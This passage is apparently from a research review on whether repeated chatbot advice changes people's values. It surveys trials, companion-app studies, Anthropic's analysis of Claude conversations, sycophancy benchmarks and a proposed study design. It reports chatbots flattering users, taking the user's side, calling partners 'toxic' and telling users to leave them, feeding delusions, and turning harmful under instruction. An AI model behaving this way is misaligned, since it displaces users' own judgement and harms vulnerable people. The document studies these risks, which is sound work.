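The conditions that the researchers assigned at random had smaller, less intuitive effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice mode were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages disappeared with heavier use.

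Even these comparisons have a weakness, because they adjust for time spent with ChatGPT, which the assigned condition affected. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people assigned to type. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual for their group than someone who talked for ten minutes. Comparing the two partly undoes the randomisation, because they may differ in other ways, such as how much they wanted company.

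On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

The two papers on this trial also show why outcomes should be measured separately. People assigned to personal topics became more willing to confide in a chatbot, but scored lower on emotional dependence than people who chose their own topics. A company that monitored only emotional dependence could miss a change in whom its users turn to.

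Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit or harm from relationship-seeking chatbots. After four weeks, people who used them differed from people who used distant versions by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and by a non-significant 0.04 in social health. The relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over time.

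People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, which suggests that the emotional conversations neither helped nor harmed them. Luettgau and colleagues likewise found no lasting gain in well-being from discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby.

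In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (d = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with others. The researchers think people found friends and family less satisfying because they compared them with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. The effect does not seem limited to isolated people, since the strength of someone's social network did not significantly change the main results.

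It is less clear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives than they would have been without AI. The group with no chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, and the question about social satisfaction was in the weekly ones. The neutral chatbot might instead have made people more satisfied, for instance by suggesting how a friend might see a disagreement.

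### People who choose companion apps

The participants in these trials used whatever chatbot the researchers gave them, mostly for a few minutes a day. People who use companion apps have sought them out, may talk to them for hours, and may think of the chatbot as a partner, so the trial results may not apply to them. But self-selection and dropout make it hard to separate cause and effect in studies of real companion users.

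Companion app users are self-selected, so they differ from non-users before they start using the app. In one Replika forum post, someone who has been losing friends and struggling with loneliness asks whether the app could help. Researchers who surveyed this person a year later and found them lonely could easily blame Replika, even though the loneliness came first.

The post comes from the data for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University that tried to deal with this problem. The researchers identified 3,451 Replika users on Reddit by searching for phrases such as "my Replika". They collected everything these users had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. For comparison, they collected two years of posts from people in forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, people in forums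 about voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

They matched Replika users with others who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress before the starting date, and then compared how the groups changed:

estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among similar people

This comparison removes differences between the groups that were there all along and changes that affected everyone on Reddit. Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief than similar people did, but their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 companion users described emotional support and a chance to practise social situations, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal from others.

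The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika, which is doubtful when a crisis leads someone to the app. If a man's wife dies and he downloads Replika a week later, his earlier posts may look like anyone else's, and the grief in his later posts will be counted as an effect of Replika. The study also uses each person's first post in a Replika forum as their starting date, though they could have posted before trying the app or long after. The study is therefore better evidence that people who take up Replika are often going through a hard time than that Replika makes them feel worse.

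*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, reaches a more positive conclusion. One of its studies searched App Store reviews of Replika, four other companion apps, and ChatGPT for mentions of loneliness and of feeling heard. Reviews can show why some people value an app, but reviewers are self-selected too, and people who stopped using an app may never have written one. The paper's experiments provide stronger evidence, and a later paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), cites them as causal evidence that companions reduce loneliness. This finding does not contradict the longer studies, because an app can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a year later.

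*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* deals with self-selection differently, by comparing posts in a user community before and after Replika's maker removed a feature. The comparison tests whether the removal caused mourning and worse mental health. Users did not choose when the update happened, so a sudden change in their posts is easier to attribute to it. But this design measures the effect of losing a companion, which may be quite different from the effect of having one.

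Dropout is the other problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 (37.1%) responded to a second survey about a year later. It concludes that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with other people.

To see how much dropout can matter, suppose an app benefits 500 people and harms another 500. If 60% of those who benefited but only 15% of those who were harmed answer the second survey, there will be 300 responses from the first group and 75 from the second, a response rate of 37.5%. The survey would then suggest that 80% of users benefited, when only half did. Dropout could also hide benefits, if people who made new friends lost interest in both the app and the survey. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

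About a quarter of those who returned (108 of 439) no longer used chatbots. The main analysis counts them as having no AI companionship, so it partly compares people who stopped with people who continued. The results were similar when the researchers excluded those who had stopped. But people who see less of their friends may turn to a chatbot for company, and two surveys a year apart can't show which change came first.

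Users may also carry attitudes from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. About three-quarters completed the four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companions, but their perceptions of the two began to converge in the third week.

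This suggests that some of what people experience in a companion comes from their own expectations, so a general assistant could come to play the same role. But all the participants already had a companion, so the study does not show whether newcomers would respond the same way.

### Whether repeated conversations change values

None of these studies reports whether people's values changed.

| Study | Period | Main outcomes |
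|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Choice of adviser, feeling understood, social satisfaction |
| Fang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues (same trial) | 28 days | Loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence, choice of confidant |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Liking, attachment, well-being, beliefs about AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Closeness, willingness to follow advice, comfort with different advisers |
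| Yuan and colleagues | Two years | Signs of grief, loneliness and distress in posts |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | Well-being, contact with other people |
| Hwang and colleagues | Four weeks | Perceptions of the chatbot, attachment |

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to measuring a change in values. Before the trial, participants rated the importance of ten values from Schwartz's theory, from 0 (opposed to their principles) to 8 (of supreme importance), and answered a questionnaire about moral principles. The researchers used the answers to build the profiles for one group's chatbot but did not ask the questions again after the fifth conversation. Repeating them would have given a first indication of whether five days of relationship advice can change someone's priorities.

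Rahman and colleagues ran the only experiment on how chatbots that recommend nothing affect people's value priorities. They found a shift, but it was gone by the next task. If almost nothing carries over between conversations, the shift cannot accumulate. But their participants moved on to a different person's dilemma. A student who asks about her own family every week returns to the same question, and each conversation could revive the considerations stressed in the last one.

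The woman who quarrelled with her partner could also change her values because she hears from fewer people. If she stops ringing her sister, she loses someone who knows her partner and might explain why he keeps cancelling holidays, so a one-sided reply from the AI is more likely to go uncorrected. The small shifts in whom people say they would ask could be an early sign of this. But in the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as people with the neutral one, so the flattery did not seem to reduce their chances of hearing another view.

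## What conversation records and tests of models show

In trials, people talk to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, often about a topic the researchers chose. AI companies have records of conversations that people started on their own. These records can show how often users ask a chatbot to judge their partners and how it answers, but it is harder to tell from them whether the answers changed anyone. Researchers also test models without users, by sending prepared messages and scoring the replies.

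### How researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They rated disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs, or to value judgements or actions that are not their own. They distinguished three kinds:

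- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for instance because the chatbot confirms that a neighbour is spying on them through the television.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, so its values could replace theirs.
- Action distortion potential: the user leaves decisions or actions that depend on values to the chatbot, for instance by sending a breakup message exactly as it wrote it.

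If the woman who quarrelled with her partner asks whether he still loves her, an overconfident answer could distort her view of reality. If she keeps asking whether he treated her badly, she is letting the AI make a value judgement for her. "Should I leave him?" can involve both a value judgement and an action.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. These were authority projection (treating the chatbot as a superior authority), attachment (a strong emotional bond with it), reliance and dependency (needing it to get through the day) and vulnerability (such as acute distress or a major life disruption).

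The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. For value judgements, "mild" means that the user occasionally asks for the chatbot's opinion, and "severe" means that the user systematically leaves moral judgement to it. If the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret.
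3. Opus described what the user and the chatbot had done, leaving out private details.
4. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and grouped them into clusters. A model then summarised each cluster, with illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotes. The researchers read these summaries rather than the conversations.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe".

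Fifty conversations are also too few to establish how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation as severe. Opus rated roughly 710 conversations as having severe value judgement distortion potential. If it wrongly gave this rating to one in 300 of the conversations that passed the screening, about half of those 710 ratings would be mistakes. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening made the opposite error and discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential.

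### How common the potential for distortion is

Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

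Severe forms of the other amplifying factors were rarer, at 1 in 1,200 for attachment, 1 in 2,500 for reliance and 1 in 3,900 for authority projection.

These rates are low partly because people use Claude mostly for work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. The 8% includes conversations where the risk was of false beliefs or delegated actions, so the share with a risk to value judgements is probably lower.

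Even a low rate can mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, about 48,000 of them would have severe value judgement distortion potential. But that rate comes from conversations with Claude, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently and attract different users.

Conversations with more vulnerable users had more disempowerment potential and more often showed signs of actual distortion. This is only weak evidence that distress makes people easier to influence, because people in a crisis need more advice. The same model also rated vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same text, so a dramatic conversation may have raised both ratings.

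Disempowerment potential also seems to have increased between late 2024 and late 2025, based on a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It rose within high-risk topics such as relationships too, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase. But different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

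### Verdicts on partners

In a typical conversation with potential for value judgement distortion, the user asks for a verdict and Claude gives one. Sharma and colleagues examined clusters covering 7,883 conversations in which this potential was moderate or severe. Claude most often judged someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life.

One severe cluster concerned romantic relationships. In conversations of 15 to more than 200 exchanges, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly". Claude called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave or block them. Users rarely objected. These conversations mostly stayed at the same level, unlike most other conversations that distorted people's view of reality, which escalated. Users kept returning for another verdict on the same situation.

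Anthropic stresses that the users were not passively manipulated, because they asked for these answers and Claude gave them. This describes the conversations fairly, but it doesn't settle whether the influence was undue, because it is doubtful that a request made in distress counts as permission.

The ratings also leave out an important form of influence, flattery that strengthens one of a user's values at the expense of another. Opus had instructions not to count cases where Claude merely agreed with a value judgement the user had already expressed, which makes sense for a study of values that replace the user's own. If the woman writes that her independence matters more than anything, and Claude warmly agrees every time, the conversation could be rated "none". It would count only if Claude added verdicts of its own, for instance about her partner's character.

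### Regretted actions, but no detected change in values

The study found signs of actual reality distortion, such as users adopting a conspiracy theory and acting on it, in about 0.048% of conversations (1 in 2,100). It found signs of actual action distortion in another 0.018% (1 in 5,500). In the latter, users had typically sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

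These are regretted decisions, and the researchers detected no case in the main sample where a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. They also found no confirmed example while developing the classifier, so nobody knows how well it would recognise one. It flagged some conversations in the sample of those rated thumbs up or down, but it is hard to say how reliable those flags are.

A single transcript could hardly reveal such a change. A reader would need to know what the woman valued before and after the conversation, and whether she came to the new view in a way that makes it her own. The transcript usually contains only what she said during the conversation. If earlier conversations had already influenced her, even her first message would be a poor guide to her original values.

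Users' regret can help identify bad messages, but it is a poor sign of whether their values have changed. A message can go wrong within minutes, and the user may come back to complain. Someone whose values have changed may never regret it, and if she does two years later, she is unlikely to return to the same conversation to say so. The study would be especially likely to miss the student who asked about family obligations for a year, because it looked at each conversation in isolation.

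One cluster summary describes users who ended relationships on the basis of Claude's moral judgements. This doesn't establish that Claude influenced their decisions, because they may have had good reasons to leave and might have left anyway. The researchers also warn that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

A rating of potential therefore doesn't measure the actual effect, and could overstate or understate it. A user may ask for forty verdicts and follow none of them. The "thinking partners" that Rahman and colleagues tested never recommended anything, so Opus would probably have rated most of those conversations "none", but the conversations briefly shifted people's value priorities.

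### The values Claude expresses

Conversation records can also show which values a chatbot brings up. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 Claude conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for interpretation rather than mostly factual answers. A model then listed the values Claude and the user expressed in each conversation.

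The study found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide a reply, a much broader definition than Schwartz's. The most common values were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%), which describe how an assistant works more than what it considers important in life.

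The values Claude expressed depended strongly on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were much more common in relationship advice than in other conversations. But those other conversations included tasks such as writing marketing copy, so the difference doesn't establish that Claude had the same slant as the student's chatbot, which wrote a lot about boundaries and little about what she might owe her family. To find such a slant, researchers would have to compare Claude's advice with that of human advisers from different backgrounds, or check how often it mentions obligations when a user mentions boundaries.

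Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations and resisted them in about 5%. When it was supportive and the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. The researchers call this mirroring and leave open whether it is appropriate or sycophantic. For example, repeating a user's concern for honesty may help her think or just please her.

Mirroring is also different from value convergence. The study did not record who mentioned a value first, so a match could mean that Claude picked up the user's value or that the user picked up Claude's. The researchers often assume that Claude picked up the user's, since the user speaks first. Even with the order recorded, a user who repeats the word "boundaries" may only be adopting Claude's vocabulary. Anthropic has also replaced the models in this study several times since.

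### Tests that score models

A benchmark gives every model the same kind of task and scores the replies. Unlike conversation records, it allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and developers can run it before releasing one.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model protects the user's self-image when it should challenge them. Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests whether a model feeds delusions. HumaneBench, by the Silicon Valley collective Building Humane Technology, tests whether models put users' well-being first (Digital Watch, *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*). MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the broadest of these benchmarks.

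| Benchmark | What the model receives | What the score covers | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT | Single requests for advice and Reddit posts about conflicts | Validating, hedging, accepting the user's framing, taking the user's side | GPT-4o for most behaviours |
| Spiral-Bench | 20-turn conversations with a model that plays a trusting, excitable user | Pushback, calming and referral to help; flattery, escalation and support for delusions | GPT-5 |
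| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios, including body image and unhealthy relationships | Respect for attention, empowerment, honesty, safety, long-term well-being | Three AI models |
| ImpactBench | Conversations with a model that plays a teenager or adult and presses for a bad reply | More than 800 good and bad behaviours | An AI model |

Klem and Peters (2026) report the newest ELEPHANT results in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They tested each model through its website and through its API, the connection that lets other software use the model directly. Most researchers use the API because it is easier to automate, but most people use the website or app.

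| Share of results rated sycophantic, all four kinds combined | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the website. Companies may add instructions there that make replies warmer, but the study could not identify the cause. The combined figures also include reassurance and gentle criticism, which can be what an upset person needs.

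A stricter part of the test gives the model the same conflict twice, told once by each side, and counts the model as sycophantic if it clears both people of blame. DeepSeek cleared both people in 82.3% of cases through the API but 43.0% on the website, while ChatGPT did so more often on the website. This part depends less on whether the Reddit vote was right, because it checks the model's consistency. It is also closest to the woman's situation, since a model that fails it would tell her partner that he was in the right too.

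Spiral-Bench scores varied widely between models when the test launched in 2025. The Decoder reports more than 86 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, but 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Later findings are a reason not to rely on a single score. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations based on the test and had two people grade every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, the opposite of what Klem and Peters found for ChatGPT-5.3. When the researchers retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed completely. The two graders agreed only moderately about how strong each behaviour was (a correlation of 0.41).

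Test results also depend on the simulated user. *AI Induced Psychosis* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users. Most personal advice also has little to do with delusions, so a model could score well on Spiral-Bench and still give one-sided answers about a user's partner.

HumaneBench tests each model with its default behaviour, with instructions to prioritise well-being, and with instructions to disregard it. According to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, all 15 models behaved acceptably by default, but 67% became harmful when told to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well under pressure. Few users would give such an instruction, but a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model could. The result is therefore better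 evidence of how easily a business could misuse a model than of what a vulnerable user would normally read.

ImpactBench comes closest to testing influence on values, because one of the behaviours it scores is making value judgements on the user's behalf. Its first release covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations. In the agency and purpose category, models showed the desired behaviour 56.0% of the time and avoided the undesired behaviour 43.9% of the time. In one conversation, a model first gave the user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told them to turn it down when pressed for an answer. A single-message test would have missed this. But the simulated users are designed to press hard, so the percentages don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

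### Whether any score predicts a change in users

No benchmark score has been shown to predict how much a model changes its users' values, or even their moral judgements. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that a model can pass a test of support for agency without making anyone more autonomous, and says that linking scores to real outcomes is an essential next step.

The benchmarks disagree about which models are sycophantic. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly tests whether a model gives in to users on factual questions, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both results can be correct, since a model may give in on facts and still tell someone they behaved badly, but they can't both predict the same effect on users.

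The experiments on interpersonal conflict are indirect evidence for ELEPHANT, since replies that took the user's side left people surer they were right than critical replies did. But nobody has checked whether models that score higher on ELEPHANT have a larger effect on people. Kirk and colleagues came closer to establishing such a link for attachment. They rated existing models on the same scale as the chatbots in their trial, but measured attachment only to the trial's chatbots.

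Google DeepMind found that manipulative tactics did not consistently predict changes of mind. A benchmark that counted those tactics could therefore have correctly identified the more manipulative version of the model and still been wrong about which version influenced people more.

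## How to design a study that can detect value change

Benchmarks evaluate models, so they can't show whether users' values change. To detect that, researchers would have to follow users for months, measure their values directly, and estimate how those values would have developed without the AI advice. Nobody has published such a study, but most of the methods exist. The study should be able to detect a change like that of the student who spent a year asking a chatbot about family obligations.

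### The quantity to estimate

The effect on the student is the difference between her values after a year of AI advice and what they would have been without it. Nobody can observe her values in the year that didn't happen, so researchers cannot calculate the effect for her alone. They can estimate an average by randomly assigning many people to have AI advice or not:

average effect = average change in the AI group − average change in the control group

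Suppose participants' average rating of the importance of independence rises over six months by 0.5 points in the AI group and by 0.3 in the control group, perhaps because many participants are young and leaving home. The estimated effect of the AI advice is the difference, 0.2 points, not 0.5. Rahman and colleagues used the same calculation for a single conversation.

The study could last six months, with surveys at the start, middle and end, and a final one three months later. Participants should answer each survey at least a week after their last conversation about a personal problem. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the shift was gone by the next task, so a survey within an hour of the conversation would mostly record value priorities. A change that is still there after a week, and three months after the study period, is more likely to be a change in the value hierarchy.

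Researchers can't make participants confide in an assigned chatbot, and some of the control group will use one anyway. The main analysis should still compare participants by the group they were assigned to, because people who follow instructions differ from people who don't. In their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues recorded participants' use of other AI systems and found that adjusting for it did not change the results. This check is useful, but the assigned chatbot may affect how much people use other AI systems, so adjusting for that use can introduce bias.

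### Which control group to use

Each control group answers a different question.

| Control group | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI for personal problems | Does AI advice change values compared with what people would otherwise do? |
| An unrelated activity, such as word games | Does it change them more than any daily routine on a screen would? |
| The same AI with neutral instructions | Does this chatbot's slant or flattery make a difference? |
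| Fixed text | Does conversation add anything to reading similar considerations? |
| A human adviser | Does AI change values more than a person would, or in another direction? |

Only the first group matches the quantity above. Its members would carry on asking friends, reading advice columns or keeping problems to themselves. They could still use AI for work, since few people would give it up entirely for six months.

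Once researchers have found an effect, the other groups help explain it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, so they had a daily task but no companion chatbot. Fixed text is harder to use when participants bring their own problems than when they all discuss the same dilemma, because no single text fits everyone. Researchers could instead show each person the replies that someone with a similar problem received, with private details removed.

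A neutral AI is risky as the only control. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues told to recommend nothing still shifted people's priorities, so two AI groups could both move in the same direction and the comparison would show no effect. If there is money for a third group, it should probably have human advisers. A 0.2-point change in people's values caused by AI would be much less worrying if six months with a trained volunteer changed them just as much.

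### Measuring the four outcomes

The study needs separate measures of decisions, moral judgements, values and choice of adviser. Preferably, each should also have a check that does not rely on self-report.

| Outcome | Main measure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | What participants planned before getting advice, and what they later did | Records such as a new lease; a friend's report |
| Moral judgements | Ratings of acts in their own dispute and in fictional cases | The other person's account of the dispute |
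| Values | Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) and forced choices | A friend's answers about the participant |
| Choice of adviser | Short diary entries on whom they last consulted | A friend's report of how often they talk |

Recording participants' plans before they receive advice helps identify advice they would have acted on anyway. Researchers would also prompt participants, perhaps twice a week, to note in a diary whether they had discussed a personal problem since the last prompt and with whom. This relies less on memory than asking about the past six months. More frequent prompts might change behaviour by reminding people to talk to someone.

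The PVQ-RR suits repeated surveys because it is short. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that 90% of respondents finish it in four to eight minutes. Its reliability, meaning how consistently people answer the portraits for the same value, averages 0.72 for the nineteen values and 0.77 for ten broader ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The questionnaire asks about life in general, but researchers can change the instructions to ask about one setting. Giving the student both a general version and one about her family would show whether she now prizes independence everywhere or only at home.

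People can remember their answers if a study repeats the same portraits. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by splitting the questionnaire into three parts, which they first tested on 100 other people. Scores on the four higher-order groups of values correlated at 0.79 on average between parts, but average scores differed by up to 0.37 points. This difference is as large as some of the effects they were looking for, so they varied the order of the parts. A six-month study should either split the questionnaire and vary the order in the same way, or use the full questionnaire each time.

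Centring means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings, which shows how important each value is to them relative to the others. Schwartz recommends it because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. But centring also makes each score depend on all the ratings. If a participant's rating of independence of action rises by 1.9 points and the other ratings stay the same, the average across nineteen values rises by 0.1. The centred score for independence then rises by 1.8, and the other eighteen scores each fall by 0.1, even though the participant cares about those values as much as before.

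A person's average rating across all values may also carry information. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) argues that someone who rates all values highly may be more guided by values in general, rather than just inclined to give high ratings. If a man comes out of a depression and starts to care more about everything, centring would hide the change, so researchers should report the uncentred ratings as well.

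Forced choices provide a check that does not depend on a rating scale. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) showed Australian adults 21 sets of five values and asked them to pick the most and least important in each set. Each pair of values appeared together exactly once. Respondents can't call everything very important, so the method measures their priorities directly.

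Reports from friends and family have their own biases. If the woman calls her sister less often, the sister may be quick to think the chatbot has made her selfish. Friends and family will also often know who has been using AI, so their reports should be used to check the main measures, not replace them.

### Changes that only look like value change

Participants who guess that a study is about values may give the answers they think the researchers want. Rahman and colleagues told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and explained its real purpose at the end. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that people may also talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are keeping the logs. Even answering a values questionnaire can affect later answers, but the effect should be about the same in a control group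 that fills in the same surveys.

People can also change how they use a scale. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has an agonizing kidney stone and rates the same back pain at 3. The back pain is the same, but the person's idea of the worst possible pain has changed. Similarly, the student might rate her need for independence lower after meeting people who have cut off their families, without wanting independence any less.

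Another kind of response shift is reprioritisation, in which people change how much importance they give to different parts of life. This complicates comparisons of quality of life, but here it is what researchers want to detect, so they can't use a statistical correction that removes every kind of response shift.

A common check is to ask people at the end of the study to rate both their current values and their values at the start, so that both ratings use the same standard. This works poorly for values because people have theories about how they have changed. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, participants saw most of their values as becoming more important over time. Making the comparison also led them to rate openness values as more important in the present. Forced choices are a better check because they have no scale for people to reinterpret.

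Recovery from distress is a harder problem, because it may change people's actual priorities as well as their answers. *The Benefits of Self-Transcendence* explains that some values in Schwartz's theory express a need to control anxiety and threat. A woman whose relationship is falling apart may therefore value security more than usual. When she feels safer three months later, security matters less to her and independence matters more by comparison. If she has been talking to a chatbot in the meantime, researchers without a control group would attribute this change to the chatbot.

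Random assignment solves this problem only if both groups recover at the same speed. If the chatbot speeds up recovery, the groups will differ for a while even if it promotes no values. Adjusting for distress at the three-month survey wouldn't fix this, because the chatbot may have affected that distress. A late survey, when most people in both groups have recovered, is more informative. Better still, researchers could enrol a broad group of people, measure their values, and follow them for six months, during which some would go through a breakup or a bereavement.

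### An index of movement towards the AI

A change in values does not have to be a change towards the AI's values. To test for value convergence, researchers need three measurements for each user: earlier values (v0), later values (v1) and the values the AI expresses (a). A natural index is

movement towards the AI = (v1 − v0)·(a − v0) / |a − v0|²

For a single value, this simplifies to the change in the user's rating divided by the original gap between the user and the AI. Suppose a user rates independence at 4, the AI's replies correspond to 6, and the user later rates it at 5. The change is 1 and the gap was 2, so the index is 1 / 2 = 0.5, meaning the user has moved halfway to the AI's position. A score of 0 means no movement towards the AI, 1 means the user has closed the gap, and a negative score means the user has moved away.

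For several values, the dot in the formula means multiplying each value's change by its gap and adding the products. The denominator is the sum of the squared gaps. If the same user also rates dependability at 5 both times and the AI's replies correspond to 4, the index falls to (1 × 2 + 0 × −1) / (2² + 1²) = 0.4. Changes in values on which the user and the AI already agreed do not affect the index, so researchers should report them separately.

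Researchers could measure a by giving the model a fixed set of dilemmas, then having people read its replies and complete the PVQ-RR as they think this adviser would. This might work better than having the model fill in the questionnaire, because its answers may not reflect the values its advice promotes. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that such scales are best suited to the humans they were developed for. The model's replies to the study's participants would be less suitable than its replies to fixed dilemmas, because chatbots often mirror the user's values, which would make a depend on v0.

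Researchers can also set the AI's position themselves. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) randomly made an assistant introverted or extroverted and gave it an opinion on the topic under discussion. A study of values could compare a version that stresses independence with one that stresses family duty, and check whether users' values shift in opposite directions.

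### Why measurement error looks like convergence

Measurement error in v0 inflates the index through regression to the mean. For example, suppose two users' true rating of independence is 4 throughout, and the AI's rating is 6. By chance, the first survey records one user at 3 and the other at 5. The second survey correctly records both at 4. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the shift that Teng and colleagues reported.

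| | v0 as recorded | v1 | Change × gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User recorded too low | 3 | 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 9 |
| User recorded too high | 5 | 4 | −1 × 1 = −1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 10 |

Dividing the totals gives 2 / 10 = 0.2. The two users seem to have moved a fifth of the way towards the AI, although neither changed. The errors don't cancel out because the user recorded too low has both a bigger apparent change and a bigger gap.

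Averaging the two individual scores, 0.33 and −1, would give −0.33, which is no better. The −1 dominates the average because that user's recorded gap is so small. For three or more values that can vary independently, with random errors of similar size, the average of individual scores also tends to be too high.

Each user therefore needs a matched control, someone with similar starting values and a similar problem who did not get advice from the AI. Researchers calculate the control's index using the same a. If users score 0.5 and their controls score 0.2, the estimated movement due to the AI is 0.3. In a trial with one chatbot, the whole control group can serve as the comparison. If users talk to different chatbots, researchers have to calculate each control's index with the matched user's a, because a different a changes the gap and therefore the size of the error.

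### When the average is zero

The average effect can be zero even when people's values have changed. If a chatbot moves half its users 0.4 standard deviations towards independence and the other half 0.4 towards loyalty, the average stays the same. A sycophantic chatbot could plausibly do this by encouraging people in whichever direction they already lean.

Measuring how far each person moved, regardless of direction, counts measurement error as change. If error alone raises or lowers someone's score by half a point, they will appear to have moved half a point. Rahman and colleagues rejected a distance measure for a similar reason, since their surveys used different portraits.

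It is better to test whether values become more spread out in the AI group than in the control group, though this takes many more people. If the movements in the example are unrelated to where people started, the standard deviation rises by only about 8%, and detecting that would take roughly 1,400 people per group. If people move further in the direction they already lean, the standard deviation rises by about a third, which is much easier to detect.

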